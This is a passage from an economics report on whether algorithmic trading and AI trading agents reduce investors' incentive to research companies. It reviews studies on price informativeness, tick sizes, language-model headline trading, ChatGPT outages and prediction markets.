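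Buying a different AI model is a weak way for an analyst to dissent, because the models make similar errors. Visiting the supplier is better, because her mistakes about a factory yard have little to do with a language model's mistakes about a balance sheet. She must also trust what she saw enough to give her independent forecast the correct weight against those 100 agents, which is about 34%. If she mistook the agents for 100 separate opinions, she would give her own forecast only 1% and hardly trade on it.

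None of the simulations of shared errors tested whether such people would appear. The simulated markets that Ross and colleagues ran had no independent researchers, and Kohli's simulated markets had no arbitrageurs who could respond to the agents. Both sets of simulations may therefore overstate how wrong prices would become.

However, dissenters might have too little money to correct the price. Suppose that AI agents managing 95% of the market's money value the heat-pump maker at $50 a share, while people managing the other 5% know that it is worth $54. The price is the weighted average of the two valuations, $50.20, if both groups are equally willing to take risks for the money they manage and the number of shares has no effect. The dissenters can expect to gain $3.80 a share, so their research may well be profitable. But other people learn almost nothing from the price. Good profits should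 bring the dissenters more money to manage, though perhaps only after the error has done harm.

A pricing error that lasts too long can also eliminate the profit. Suppose the analyst buys 40,000 shares at $50, which ties up $2 million, and her capital costs 5% a year, or $100,000. If the price rises to $54, she gains $160,000, or $100,000 after paying for her research. If the rise takes more than a year, her capital costs exceed that $100,000, and she loses money even though she was right.

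The price may also fall further before it recovers. Kohli cites evidence that language models extrapolate recent returns about three times as strongly as people do, so a fall could lead the agents to sell more. If the shares dropped to $45, the analyst would be down $200,000, and clients who can't judge her reasoning might withdraw their money and force her to sell. Brunnermeier expects people to be reluctant to bet against price movements they don't understand, for much the same reason.

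Traders who correct very brief pricing errors can also go unrewarded. After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from earlier ones, so people who had bought sound shares for pennies had to give them back.

Trading against the agents should therefore pay best when an announcement will soon show who is right, as with the heat-pump orders. Holding the shares for the six weeks until the company's report would cost the analyst less than $12,000. The cracked seals might take several winters to show up in the company's results. Waiting helped her against imitators, but if the agents never notice the seals, each year costs her another $100,000. Research into problems that surface this slowly is therefore the least likely to pay, even though the price would stay wrong the longest without it.

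## Whether faster trading has reduced investigation

Algorithmic trading became common in share markets in the early 2000s, long before AI agents could trade, so economists have had two decades to look for the damage that Stiglitz predicted. They largely agree that prices now adjust to news faster. Most studies also find that when algorithms trade more, prices reflect less of a company's earnings news in the weeks before it is reported. Economists agree less about longer horizons and about whether managers now learn less from share prices.

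### Speed and liquidity

Much of the favourable evidence concerns what happens within seconds. *The Real Effects of Algorithmic Trading* (Yan, 2019) summarizes a 2014 study by Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, which found that fast traders tend to trade against temporary pricing errors and in the same direction as later, permanent price changes. Their trades therefore move prices closer to value. The finding doesn't show who discovered the information behind those permanent changes, because a back-runner who copied an informed trader would produce the same pattern.

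*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) uses a change at the New York Stock Exchange in early 2003 to separate cause from effect. Until then, specialists (market makers) had published the best available prices by hand. The exchange automated this job with a system called Autoquote, a few stocks at a time, which gave trading programs fresher prices in some stocks than in others. Algorithmic trading and liquidity rose together. Autoquote also gave human traders fresher prices, so the programs may not explain the whole rise in liquidity.

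Neither study measures how much information anyone uncovered. If a program buys the heat-pump maker's shares within a second of the company's quarterly report, the price reaches $54 a little sooner. But the price would have risen to $52 in the weeks before the report only if someone had visited the supplier.

### How much news prices contain in advance

Weller measured this by comparing the price change when a company announces its earnings with the change over the whole preceding month. His jump ratio is

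jump ratio = (return from 1 day before the announcement to 2 days after) / (return from 21 days before to 2 days after)

counting only trading days. Suppose the analyst had bought her shares three weeks before the company's report. The price would have risen from $50 to $52 in advance and from $52 to $54 at the report, which gives a jump ratio of about one half. If nobody had investigated, the whole rise would have come at the report and the ratio would have been 1.

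Weller studied 54,879 company-quarters in the US and found that each one-standard-deviation increase in algorithmic trading reduced the information in prices before announcements by 9% to 13%. He identified algorithmic trading from patterns in order data, such as frequent cancellations and very small trades.

Algorithms might trade more in stocks that few people research anyway. To rule this out, Weller used the share price as an instrument, meaning something that changes how much algorithms trade but should have no other effect on research. US exchanges quote most shares in whole cents. If news changes a company's value by 0.05%, the price of a $100 share should move by five cents, and algorithms can compete over each cent. The value of a $10 share changes by only half a cent, so its quoted price may not move at all. Algorithms therefore have more price changes to trade on in high-priced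 shares. The price of a single share is otherwise fairly arbitrary, since a company can halve it by splitting each share into two.

However, the size of a cent relative to the share price also affects investors directly. When a cent is small relative to the price, market makers quote narrower spreads but offer fewer shares at each price, which makes it harder to buy a large number of shares, such as 40,000. Research might be less profitable in high-priced shares for that reason alone.

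The one-month window also misses trading that happens before it opens. In the original example, the analyst finished buying about six weeks before the report. The price would already have been $52 when the window opened, and the jump ratio would have been 1, the same as if she had never visited the supplier. Investigators who had learned to trade earlier would therefore produce the same ratio as investigators who had given up.

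### A randomized experiment with price steps

The US securities regulator, the SEC, ran its Tick Size Pilot from October 2016 to October 2018. It raised the tick, the smallest step by which a price can change, from one cent to five for about 1,200 randomly chosen companies worth no more than $3 billion each, and left it at one cent for a similar number. Congress wanted to know whether a larger tick would encourage firms to make markets in small companies' shares.

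A larger tick discourages algorithmic trading because a program has to bid five cents more, instead of one, to get ahead of another buyer. Prices also change less often, so there is less to gain from reacting first. In *Tick Size Tolls*, Lee and Watts (2018) found that algorithmic trading fell by about 11% in the treated stocks, and several signs suggested that investors were doing more research. Returns in the weeks before an announcement predicted the earnings surprise better, people looked up more of the companies' filings on EDGAR, and the shares moved less closely with the market. The jump ratio also fell. The summary of the published version (2021) repeats all of these findings except the fall in the jump ratio.

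The ratio probably fell because some of the price reaction moved to the weeks before the announcement, not because prices reacted more slowly once the news was out. The first day's reaction to earnings was about 7% smaller in the treated stocks, but Lee and Watts found no sign that prices took longer to finish adjusting afterwards.

The pilot assigned tick sizes at random, which makes it much better evidence than a comparison of high-priced and low-priced shares, but a larger tick affects more than algorithmic trading. Rindi and Werner (2017), in *U.S. Tick Size Pilot*, found that it made small investors' orders almost 50% more expensive and raised liquidity suppliers' profits by 40%. Chung, Lee and Rösch (2020), in *Tick size, liquidity for small and large orders, and price informativeness*, found that it made large orders cheaper. Cheaper large orders make research more profitable even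 if algorithms trade as before, so the pilot can't show how much of the extra research was due to the decline in algorithmic trading.

Two side effects make the results harder to interpret. Some market makers moved from the control stocks to the more profitable treated ones, and algorithmic trading fell in the control stocks too, so comparing the two groups probably understates the effect of the larger tick. *Tick Size and Earnings Guidance in Small-Cap Firms* also reports that treated companies gave investors significantly less guidance about future earnings, partly because investors were finding out more for themselves. Some of the new research therefore replaced information that companies would otherwise have provided.

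### Large orders, analysts and fund managers

Stiglitz argues that fast trading discourages research by making it harder to profit from large informed trades. Gider, Schmickler and Westheide collected the evidence on this link. Korajczyk and Murphy found that high-frequency trading raised the cost of large informed trades in Canada, and van Kervel and Menkveld found that fast traders in Sweden could apparently recognize large institutional orders. Tong found higher costs for US institutions, but a study of British shares found no significant effect. Most of this evidence supports Stiglitz. It is also compatible with narrower spreads, because those mainly benefit people whose orders are small enough to fill at once.

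Brokers' analysts, who sell research to these institutions, appear to have responded by producing less research. *Does Algorithmic Trading Affect Analyst Research Production?* (Bilinski, Karamanou and colleagues, 2021) studied US stocks from 2012 to 2019. Analysts issued 10.7% to 19.9% fewer forecasts and recommendations for the quarter of stocks with the most algorithmic trading than for the quarter with the least, depending on the measure of algorithmic trading. The reduction was almost twice as large before earnings announcements, when analysts mostly look for new facts, as after them, when they mostly interpret what the company has said.

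Part of the reason may be that clients now have less time to act on a report. Prices adjusted to a new recommendation almost immediately in stocks with a lot of algorithmic trading, but took at least 30 minutes longer in stocks with little.

Bilinski and colleagues tried to establish cause in three ways. The first compared each company with itself at different times, which controls only for fixed differences between companies. The second used the Tick Size Pilot, in which analysts wrote more about the treated companies. The third used a 350-microsecond delay that the exchange IEX introduced at the end of August 2016. It began for every stock at once, only weeks before the pilot, so its effect is hard to separate from those of other changes that autumn. Counting reports is also a crude way to measure research, because the tenth analyst to cover a company may add very little.

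### Profits several years ahead

Next month's earnings are only foreknowledge in Hirshleifer's sense. Prices that help to predict profits years ahead are more useful, because companies take years to plan and build a factory. The standard measure comes from Bai and colleagues. They took companies in one year and estimated how their later earnings depended on their current market value, after allowing for current earnings and industry:

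informativeness = *b* × SD(log(*M*/*A*))

Here *M* is a company's market value, *A* is its total assets, and *b* is the increase in later earnings, per dollar of current assets, that goes with a one-unit increase in log(*M*/*A*). Suppose the measure is 0.04 at five years. If investors value one company a standard deviation more highly than another in the same industry with the same current earnings, the first company will on average earn four cents more per dollar of today's assets five years later.

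Gider and colleagues applied this measure to 18 stock markets between 1993 and 2012. High-frequency trading began in 13 of them at different times, from 2003 in the United States and Germany to 2009 in India. The other five had little of it because of taxes on every trade (Seoul and Hong Kong), a ban on buying and selling the same share within a day (Shanghai and Shenzhen) or high fees (Singapore). The researchers compared changes in markets where fast trading had begun with changes in markets where it had not.

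Prices became only slightly less informative about earnings one year ahead, and the change could have been due to chance. The decline was about half a standard deviation for earnings two years ahead and 71% of a standard deviation for earnings five years ahead. Prices also became worse at predicting companies' investment, by 27% of a standard deviation at one year and 61% at five years. Mutual funds moved closer to holding the market and changed their active positions less, which suggests that their managers were acting on less research.

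These effects are large enough to call for caution. The fall at two years equals 88% of average informativeness, a very large loss to attribute to firms that rarely hold shares overnight. Sammon estimated that thirty years of passive investing caused a loss of only about a quarter. The informativeness measure is also sometimes negative, and it is noisy because some markets have only about 50 usable companies in a year. However, giving more weight to markets with more companies hardly changed the results.

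Nobody recorded when fast trading began, so Gider and colleagues used dates inferred from a lasting rise in cancelled orders or a lasting fall in trade sizes. The two measures give dates that differ by 16 months for Toronto and 24 months for London. Only 13 markets in the sample adopted fast trading, and the five that didn't are all in Asia. The study also compares late adopters with markets that had already adopted, which can bias the estimate if the effect grows over time. In the study's favour, price informativeness followed similar paths in adopting and other markets before the estimated dates, and the results hold when the United States is left out.

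The long-run rise that Bai and colleagues found in the United States was over 50% for S&P 500 companies between 1960 and 2010. This result is also fragile, because the paper's first version, from December 2013, found no improvement since 1960. The revised and published versions report the increase and concentrate on the S&P 500, whose members changed less in character than other listed companies did.

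In *Where Has All the Data Gone?*, Farboodi, Matray and colleagues (2020) extended the comparison to other US companies and found that the gains had gone to a minority of them. The figures below come from their fitted trend lines at a five-year horizon. Growth companies have a high market value relative to their accounts, and value companies have a low one.

| Group of US companies | Informativeness in 1962 | Informativeness in 2010 |
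|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 0.038 | 0.064 |
| 500 largest | 0.048 | 0.064 |
| All except the 500 largest | 0.054 | 0.003 |
| Large growth companies | 0.053 | 0.093 |
| Small growth companies | 0.054 | −0.004 |
| Large value companies | 0.005 | −0.005 |
| Small value companies | 0.017 | −0.007 |

Prices of smaller companies had lost nearly all their power to predict earnings. The companies themselves had changed, so investors didn't necessarily know less about them. When Farboodi and colleagues allowed for changes in growth and volatility, they found that information about most companies had stagnated, while information about large growth companies had increased. They attribute this to big companies becoming bigger, which let investors place larger bets on what they learned about them. The published version (2022) reaches the same conclusion.

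We can't tell from these trends whether fast trading did harm, because they are straight lines fitted to fifty years of data, and high-frequency trading existed for fewer than ten of those years. They still cast some doubt on the results of Gider and colleagues, who found somewhat larger losses of informativeness among large companies than among small ones, although the difference was statistically weak. In the S&P 500, informativeness kept rising steadily after 2003. Fast trading could have slowed that rise, but a loss as large as the international estimates imply should have been visible.

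### Whether managers learn less from prices

A company's investment should respond more strongly to changes in its market value when its share price contains more information that managers don't already have. Three groups of researchers used this response to test whether trading algorithms have effects outside the market, and reached different conclusions.

In *The Effect of Tick Size on Managerial Learning from Stock Prices*, Ye, Zheng and Zhu found that during the Tick Size Pilot, the response of investment to share prices rose by 58% from its earlier level in companies with the larger tick. The increase occurred mainly where algorithmic trading had fallen most and where people had looked up more filings. The response of investment to companies' own cash flow did not change, which suggests that managers were learning from the share price rather than simply becoming freer to invest.

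Information also reached companies outside the pilot. Their investment responded more strongly to the share prices of treated companies in the same industry, and less strongly to the prices of control companies. Their managers had neither traded the treated shares nor paid for research on them, so this is rare direct evidence that outsiders benefit from research as described at the start.

A 58% rise still seems large for an 11% fall in algorithmic trading, and cheaper large orders may have contributed to it. Ye and colleagues warn against expecting effects of this size in large companies, whose managers have better information of their own.

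Using US data collected since 2012, Yan also concluded that algorithmic trading weakens the link between companies' share prices and their investment. The effect was stronger for companies that few analysts cover, and companies performed worse after periods of heavy algorithmic trading. To establish causation, Yan used share price as an instrument, as Weller did. That choice is harder to defend here, because companies with high share prices have often done well recently, and recent success may affect how they invest.

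In contrast, Aliyev, Huseynov and Rzayev (2022), in *Algorithmic Trading and Investment-to-Price Sensitivity*, found that algorithmic trading strengthened the link between share prices and investment. In US data from 1996 to 2019, an average level of algorithmic trading increased the effect of a share-price change on the next year's capital spending by 50%. People also downloaded more company filings where algorithms were more active, the reverse of what the pilot suggests. One of their causal tests compared New York stocks, which received Autoquote in 2003, with Nasdaq stocks, which didn't. But Nasdaq had many technology companies that were still recovering from the dot-com crash, so their investment might have changed differently even without Autoquote.

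Part of the disagreement may come from treating all algorithms alike. In a random sample of 120 stocks, Aliyev and colleagues found that the more chances there were to profit from briefly outdated prices, the weaker the link was between prices and investment. Their published paper, *The good and evil of algos* (2025), separates algorithms that supply liquidity, by posting offers for others to accept, from those that demand it, by accepting other people's offers. The first kind encouraged research, while the second discouraged it. This fits the theory fairly well, since snipers and back-runners profit mainly by accepting other people's offers, while competition between market makers makes it cheaper to trade on research.

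### Where the findings conflict

Prices can react faster to news even while investors do less research, because research uncovers information before it becomes news. The pilot showed the reverse of both effects. Prices in treated stocks anticipated earnings better, but according to research that Ye and colleagues cite, they responded more slowly to news.

The findings about managers conflict, perhaps partly because the studies used different experiments. Weller, Yan and the studies of the pilot all relied on the size of the tick relative to the share price. Any direct effect of ticks on research would appear in all of them, so they aren't fully independent evidence. Autoquote made programs faster without changing the tick, and the study that used it found a benefit. Small ticks, which make large orders harder to fill, may therefore have caused much of the harm that the tick-based studies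 attribute to algorithms.

The international comparison and the studies of large orders are evidence against that reading, because they don't depend on ticks. Autoquote also dates from 2003, when many later strategies for anticipating orders were less developed, so its effects may differ from those of algorithms a decade later. Algorithmic trading probably reduced the information in prices shortly before announcements, by something like Weller's 9% to 13% per standard deviation. The larger losses at horizons of several years are much less certain.

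A loss of that size supports Stiglitz's view that faster trading reduces investigation, but it is far from the collapse the paradox would suggest. It also resembles the evidence on index funds, where other investors replaced part of the lost research.

### What carries over to AI agents

AI agents can take profit from investigators in the same way if they can read order flow or prices well enough. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, tested whether simulated investors that learn by trial and error could infer hidden demand from prices. The programs behaved broadly like an ideal trader who knew exactly how the market worked, though they sometimes performed worse. Human researchers should also react as they did to faster trading, because an analyst who loses a quarter of her profit has the same reason to stop whether she loses it to a fast program or a language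 model.

High-frequency traders never researched companies. They hold shares too briefly to wait for a company's report, so when analysts left, fast trading did not replace their research. An AI agent can read the supplier's job advertisements, buy the heat-pump maker's shares and hold them until the company reports. Prices might then anticipate earnings better even as human analysts disappear. The studies above can't rule this out, because none of them covered algorithms that investigate companies.

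Longer holding periods also remove a protection that investigators had. A trader who must sell by the evening can't profit from a discovery like the faulty compressor seals, which is slow to affect the share price. An agent that inferred from the analyst's orders that something was wrong could sell the shares short, betting on a fall, and wait as long as the analyst could. Small companies also lose some protection, because high-frequency traders prefer heavily traded shares, while an agent that holds for months needs far less trading volume.

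Some of the measures will need to change as well. Lee and Watts counted visits to company filings by people and excluded those by robots, so a filing read only by AI agents would appear to have no readers. Cancelled orders and tiny trades reveal a fast market maker, but not an agent that buys slowly and waits for months. The jump ratio and the five-year measure would still work, since they depend only on prices and earnings. But a fall in the jump ratio would not show whether the agents had discovered something or had only read the public record more closely.

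## What language models have done to stock prices so far

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and investors soon began using it to read company news. Economists have since tested how well language models judge that news, whether trading on their judgements is profitable, and what happens to share prices when the models go offline. Nearly all of this work concerns text that was already published, so it is better evidence of how fast prices absorb known information than of whether people still look for new information.

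### Trading on headlines

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, gave GPT-4 about 159,000 headlines on 4,123 US companies. They told the model to act as a financial expert and judge whether each headline was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. Good news scored 1, bad news −1 and an uncertain answer 0.

The headlines date from October 2021 to May 2024, and this version of GPT-4 was trained only on text up to September 2021. This matters because Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that language models recall data from their training period even when instructed to ignore it, but found no such recall of later events.

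One of the headlines reported that the insurer Cigna had dropped its pursuit of Humana and planned a large share buyback. A commercial sentiment tool rated this as good news for Humana, but GPT-4 rated it as bad because Humana's shareholders could no longer hope for a takeover premium.

Lopez-Lira and Tang then simulated a strategy that bought shares with good headlines and sold short those with bad ones. Most headlines came out while the market was closed, and most of the reaction was over by the time it opened, with shares up 1.27% on average after good news and down 1.79% after bad news. Only someone who knew the headlines in advance could have profited from those moves. Prices drifted a little further in the same direction after the opening, and the strategy earned 0.34% a day before costs, mostly from the short sales.

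Because the strategy replaced almost its whole portfolio every day, a cost of 0.10% for buying and reselling a share would have added up to about 0.19% a day, more than half of the return. At 0.20%, trading would have cost more than the strategy earned.

The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to risk, by dividing the average return above that of a safe asset by the standard deviation of returns. The strategy's annual Sharpe ratio over the whole period was 2.97 before costs, which is very high, but the ratio fell steadily during that time. The standard errors below are rough estimates, equal to one divided by the square root of the number of years.

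| Period | Sharpe ratio before costs | Rough standard error | Models that investors could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 | GPT-3 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 | GPT-3.5 from March, ChatGPT from November 30 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 | GPT-4 from March |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 | GPT-4 and its rivals |

Lopez-Lira and Tang see the decline as suggestive evidence that language models were making prices more efficient, though they acknowledge that market conditions may have contributed. The timing only partly fits the language-model explanation, because more than half of the decline came between late 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT was available for only the last month of 2022. The whole decline is about twice its standard error, but the part after 2022 could easily be due to chance.

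If the strategy's volatility didn't change, a Sharpe ratio of 1.22 means a return of about 0.14% a day. That is less than the 0.19% that trading would have cost at the lower of the two rates above, so by 2024 the strategy was probably profitable only for traders with the lowest costs.

### Reading the news and finding it out

Even if language models caused the whole decline, finding new information did not necessarily become less profitable. The strategy's returns came from understanding published news sooner than other investors did. GPT-4 added no facts to the headlines, about two thirds of which came from companies' own press releases.

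When the heat-pump maker reports its orders, the analyst already owns her 40,000 shares. If language models push the price to $54 at once instead of over two days, she gets her profit two days sooner. An investor who used to buy at $53.50 after the report, because he understood it faster than others, loses that opportunity.

Some research consists of reading, and the reward for it may well be shrinking. Lopez-Lira and Tang sorted the headlines by topic and found that prices reacted fully and immediately to earnings reports and clinical trials, but kept drifting after news of insiders' share dealings and presentations at health-care conferences, which take more interpretation. GPT-4 predicted this drift better than GPT-3.5, and much smaller models couldn't predict it at all. People who made a living from interpreting such news now compete with cheap language models.

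Language models still have more room to affect prices in small companies. For the smallest companies, prices drifted about 1% further after good overnight news than after bad. For other companies, the difference was less than 0.2%.

### What old text still contains

Analysts face a more serious threat from models that piece together scattered public clues, such as a supplier's job advertisements and a ministry's figures on heating grants, before a company reports its results. Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026) tested something close to this in *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*. They took twelve versions of OpenAI's models from 2021 to 2025, treated each as a summary of everything public up to the end of its training data, and had it rate the outlook for roughly 7,000 US shares.

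Companies with better ratings earned higher returns over the next month, and analysts raised their forecasts for them. Lehner and Lopez-Lira controlled for how the market valued each company and for standard predictors of returns. If traders had fully exploited public text, the ratings would not have helped predict returns after those controls.

The link was stronger for companies that many analysts follow, although one might expect mispricing mainly in neglected ones. Lehner and Lopez-Lira infer that the obstacle is the effort of combining qualitative information from many documents, rather than inattention. AI agents reduce that effort, so the reward for it should shrink as more investors use them. That reward probably includes some of what the heat-pump analyst earned.

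The size of the effect warrants caution. Twelve versions give only twelve starting dates, and shares tend to move together, so the evidence is weaker than a sample of 7,000 companies would suggest. Models also reach the public months after their training data end, so an investor could not have used the same model to earn a return measured from the cut-off.

Didisheim (2026), in *The Inefficient Pricing of News*, also found unused information in public text. After removing the part of the news that was predictable from a company's characteristics, he could predict returns up to 18 months ahead. Investors reacted too little to negative and quantitative news, and too much to news that was ambiguous or attracted a lot of attention.

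This can be consistent with Lopez-Lira and Tang's result, in which the drift lasted about two days, even though the two seem to conflict. Correcting an 18-month error ties up capital for far longer than correcting a two-day one, and language models don't lower the cost of holding a position that long.

### When ChatGPT goes offline

Outages cut off access to language models at times unrelated to the stock market, so they show whether investors act on what the models produce. *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that trading in US shares fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. Two articles from the researchers' university describe the eight outages, between February and August 2023, but give different figures for the fall. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* puts it at roughly 10% of average volume, and Lee's *Accounting for AI in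 the stock market* at 6%.

Chong reports that the decline became marked only about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to analyse news rather than to place orders. The decline was larger for companies that had just published news, and larger among institutions than among small investors.

Each trade also moved prices less during outages. Cheng, Lin and Zhao took this as a sign that informed trading had fallen, in line with Kyle's model. They also found that trading assisted by generative AI made prices more informative in the long run.

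Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, found the same fall in price impact but interpreted it in the opposite way. She compared 21 outages in 2023 and 2024 with the same times of day on the five previous trading days. During the outages, small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6%, bid-ask spreads narrowed, and shares moved less closely together. In her view, ChatGPT normally gives many small investors the same opinion, which makes the market less liquid and more volatile.

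Later price movements can help decide between these readings. Trades based on information should move prices permanently, while the effect of an overreaction should fade. When ChatGPT was working, prices kept falling for about 15 minutes after heavy selling by small investors, then recovered over the next few days. This fits an overreaction, but prices showed no such reversal after purchases. Both studies could be right, since Xiaoxue He looked at small investors and Cheng, Lin and Zhao found the larger effect among institutions.

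Her results also bear on whether AI assistants reduce the noise trading that makes research profitable. Small investors traded more when ChatGPT was available, but the balance between their buying and selling fluctuated less, so informed traders may have found it harder to hide their trades.

The effect on prices probably also depends on what people use the models for. Peng and co-authors found that AI-written posts from 2022 to 2024 improved price discovery on Seeking Alpha, an investment site with editors, but amplified noise trading on the unmoderated forum WallStreetBets. More noise trading would help to fund research, because informed traders profit from it.

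The benefits may also depend on how many people use the same tools. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*, a draft paper, uses outages to estimate which companies' shares depended most on ChatGPT. Prices of those shares became more efficient after ChatGPT's launch, but the gain peaked after about ten and a half months and then declined. In the paper's model, the decline occurs because traders' correlated errors eventually outweigh the better information in their orders. However, price efficiency is not the same as informativeness, and a gain that peaked in October 2023 may be a poor guide to the effects of later models.

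### Italy's ban

ChatGPT outages last only hours, which is too short for analysts to change how they work. But when Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT on March 31, 2023, the service stayed offline there for about four weeks. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the ban to compare Italian analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies.

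The Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban, especially those whose earlier reports showed signs of AI use. Forecasts became less accurate and relied more on industry-wide information. So generative AI seems to have increased the supply of research in the short run, whereas the studies of algorithmic trading found that such trading discouraged analysts from writing.

Investors also reacted more strongly to Italian companies' earnings announcements, and spreads widened. By the logic of Weller's jump ratio, a stronger reaction suggests that prices had reflected less of the news beforehand. If so, access to ChatGPT had been making prices more informative about upcoming earnings.

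The results about markets are less certain than those about analysts. An early draft, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), found that shares of the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than those of less exposed companies. The ban may have made these companies' prospects more uncertain, which alone could have widened spreads and made announcements more important. Four weeks is also too short to see whether analysts would leave the profession because AI had made their work less profitable.

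### When the models disagree

Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) found in *When Machines Disagree* that leading language models often predict different price effects from the same news. They gave headlines from 2023 and 2024 to models from six providers and asked how each headline would affect the share price over the next day, week and month. If investors all relied on models that made the same predictions from news, prices could absorb it almost immediately.

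In January 2023, for instance, the cinema chain AMC sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture and switched to licensing. Four models predicted that this would be good for the shares the next day, while OpenAI's and Google's predicted that it would be bad. OpenAI's and Google's models predicted a good effect over the next month, Mistral's predicted a bad one, and the other three rated the effect as uncertain. Across the sample, the models justified their ratings with different causes and effects, so the disagreement was more than random variation.

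Shares on which the models disagreed more had higher trading volume and lower returns over the rest of the week. The usual explanation is that pessimists can't easily sell short, so optimists push the price too high and it later falls. Disagreement also slowed the response to earnings. Large companies' prices reacted less on announcement day, and small companies' prices drifted further afterwards when the models' ratings differed more across time horizons.

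Headlines that are ambiguous to language models are probably ambiguous to people too, so the models might not be causing these effects. Cheng, Hu and Li tested this using ChatGPT outages, which keep investors from consulting the most popular model but leave the headlines just as ambiguous. During outages, the link between disagreement and the following week's returns weakened by 67%. This supports their explanation, but the effect is surprisingly large, because most outages lasted only a few hours and investors could have asked again the same evening.

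They conclude that disagreement makes prices less informative. Most of their evidence concerns what this report calls efficiency, because the earnings were already public. When other readers are slow and disagree with each other, someone who has done her own research has more time to buy.

This disagreement doesn't rule out monoculture. Models can share many errors and still differ on an ambiguous headline, and one provider accounts for most chatbot use, as Kohli's figures showed.

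### How widely investors use AI

Investors use language models far more to form opinions than to trade on their behalf. Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024) surveyed 2,175 small investors for *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* and found that nearly half already used generative AI, mainly to gather and interpret data.

Hedge funds rarely disclose what tools they use, so Sheng, Sun and colleagues inferred their use of generative AI from their trades in *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025). They had ChatGPT analyse companies' conference calls and measured how much its answers helped to explain changes in a fund's holdings, beyond what financial data explained. They estimate that 21% of hedge funds used generative AI in 2022, over 40% in 2023 and nearly 60% in 2024. This method could mistake a fund whose own analysts understood conference calls well for an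 AI user, but the researchers' survey of fund managers showed a similar trend.

FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by an industry body for wholesale markets, reports that firms are not understood to use generative AI in direct trading, and that no AI trading system is fully autonomous. Firms most often use AI as a small component of an older automated system, such as a forecast of trading volume that helps a program split a large order. Other components choose the venue for an order, a task many firms had automated at scale before the recent advances in AI.

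The FMSB based its review on discussions with its members, so it gives no share of trading volume, and its findings date from February. Breeden's speech in June described a similar situation. Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* describes one exception, the "GPT Portfolio", a deployed strategy based on language models with 50 million (presumably dollars) under management, which is tiny compared with the stock market. The price changes described above therefore mostly reflect trades by people who consulted a model, and can't show how a market full of AI trading agents would behave.

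### Whether research has become less profitable

There is little direct evidence on how the supply of research has changed since ChatGPT's release. The Italian study counted forecasts for a few weeks, but none of the other work above tracks the number of analysts or what funds spend on research and data.

Sheng and colleagues found that hedge funds that relied more on generative AI earned abnormal returns 2% to 4% a year higher than those that relied less. Trades that agreed with ChatGPT's analysis earned 2.57% a quarter, compared with 0.35% for those that didn't. Other kinds of funds had no significant gain, nor did small, young hedge funds, so using a public tool profitably seems to require data and skilled people. These results are indirect evidence that AI increased the return on analysis, at least for large hedge funds.

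Those returns may not last. In a November 2026 article in Hedgeweek, *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds*, the trading researcher Chris Taylor says that a main limitation of AI agents in quantitative trading is that profitable signals decay. He also says that the agents can't generate good ideas, because their training data contain few examples of good investment research and many of bad. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, argued in 2026 that checking which signals are real may become the scarce skill, because AI can easily produce false ones.

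Funds haven't responded by spending less, at least according to Amadeo Alentorn of Jupiter Asset Management. He told Hedgeweek that staying at the front of the field takes huge investment because "it's simply an arms race". He runs a $30 billion business, so he has some interest in describing the barriers to entry as high. JP Morgan Asset Management, quoted in the same article, believes AI has lowered those barriers for new managers.

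Alentorn's example of data that "money cannot buy" is his firm's record of its own trading, which it uses to estimate what tomorrow's trades will cost. Such data help a fund trade more cheaply on what it already knows, but they contain no new information about the companies whose shares it buys.

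## Whether forecasting markets run by AI can still inform oversight

A regulator who wants to know whether a bank will need a rescue can look at its share price, but that price also depends on interest rates, dividends and much else. She could instead open a prediction market on that question, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who puts the chance at 70% expects to gain by buying below 70 cents or selling above it, so the price ends up close to the traders' combined estimate. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, give the example of influenza, where doctors, pharmacists and laboratory staff each know a little about an outbreak. A contract on its spread gives them a reason to trade on what they know.

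Forecasting agents now trade in these markets too. If they drove out the people who gather new information, the price might reflect only what the regulator could have read herself.

### Who pays the informed trader

The heat-pump analyst made her money partly from people who sold shares to pay for a house. Few people have a comparable reason to trade a contract on a bank rescue. Without a subsidy, informed traders in that contract earn exactly what other traders lose. Chen and Pennock note that rational people who care only about expected profit would never trade in such a market, because each would assume that anyone offering a bet knew something they didn't.

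Research therefore depends on people who bet for fun, want insurance or overrate their own judgement, and they mostly bet on subjects unrelated to oversight. On Polymarket, a large blockchain-based betting exchange, professional basketball made up nearly 30% of sports activity in 2025, according to *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026). A contract on a regional bank's loan losses is unlikely to attract many of these bettors.

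### Paying for accuracy

A sponsor can make up for the missing losers. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, described the method that became standard. A program acts as market maker and always quotes a price, so even a single person can trade. If traders hold *q*₁ contracts on the first outcome, *q*₂ on the second and so on, the program calculates

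*C* = *b* × ln(e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*) + …)

and charges each trader the amount by which her purchase raises *C*. The price of outcome *i* is e^(*q*ᵢ/*b*) divided by the sum in brackets, so the prices always add up to $1. The sponsor chooses *b*. A larger *b* means that it takes more money to move the price.

If a trader moves an outcome's price from *p* to *p*′ and that outcome happens, her profit is b × ln(*p*′/*p*), which is negative if she lowered the price.

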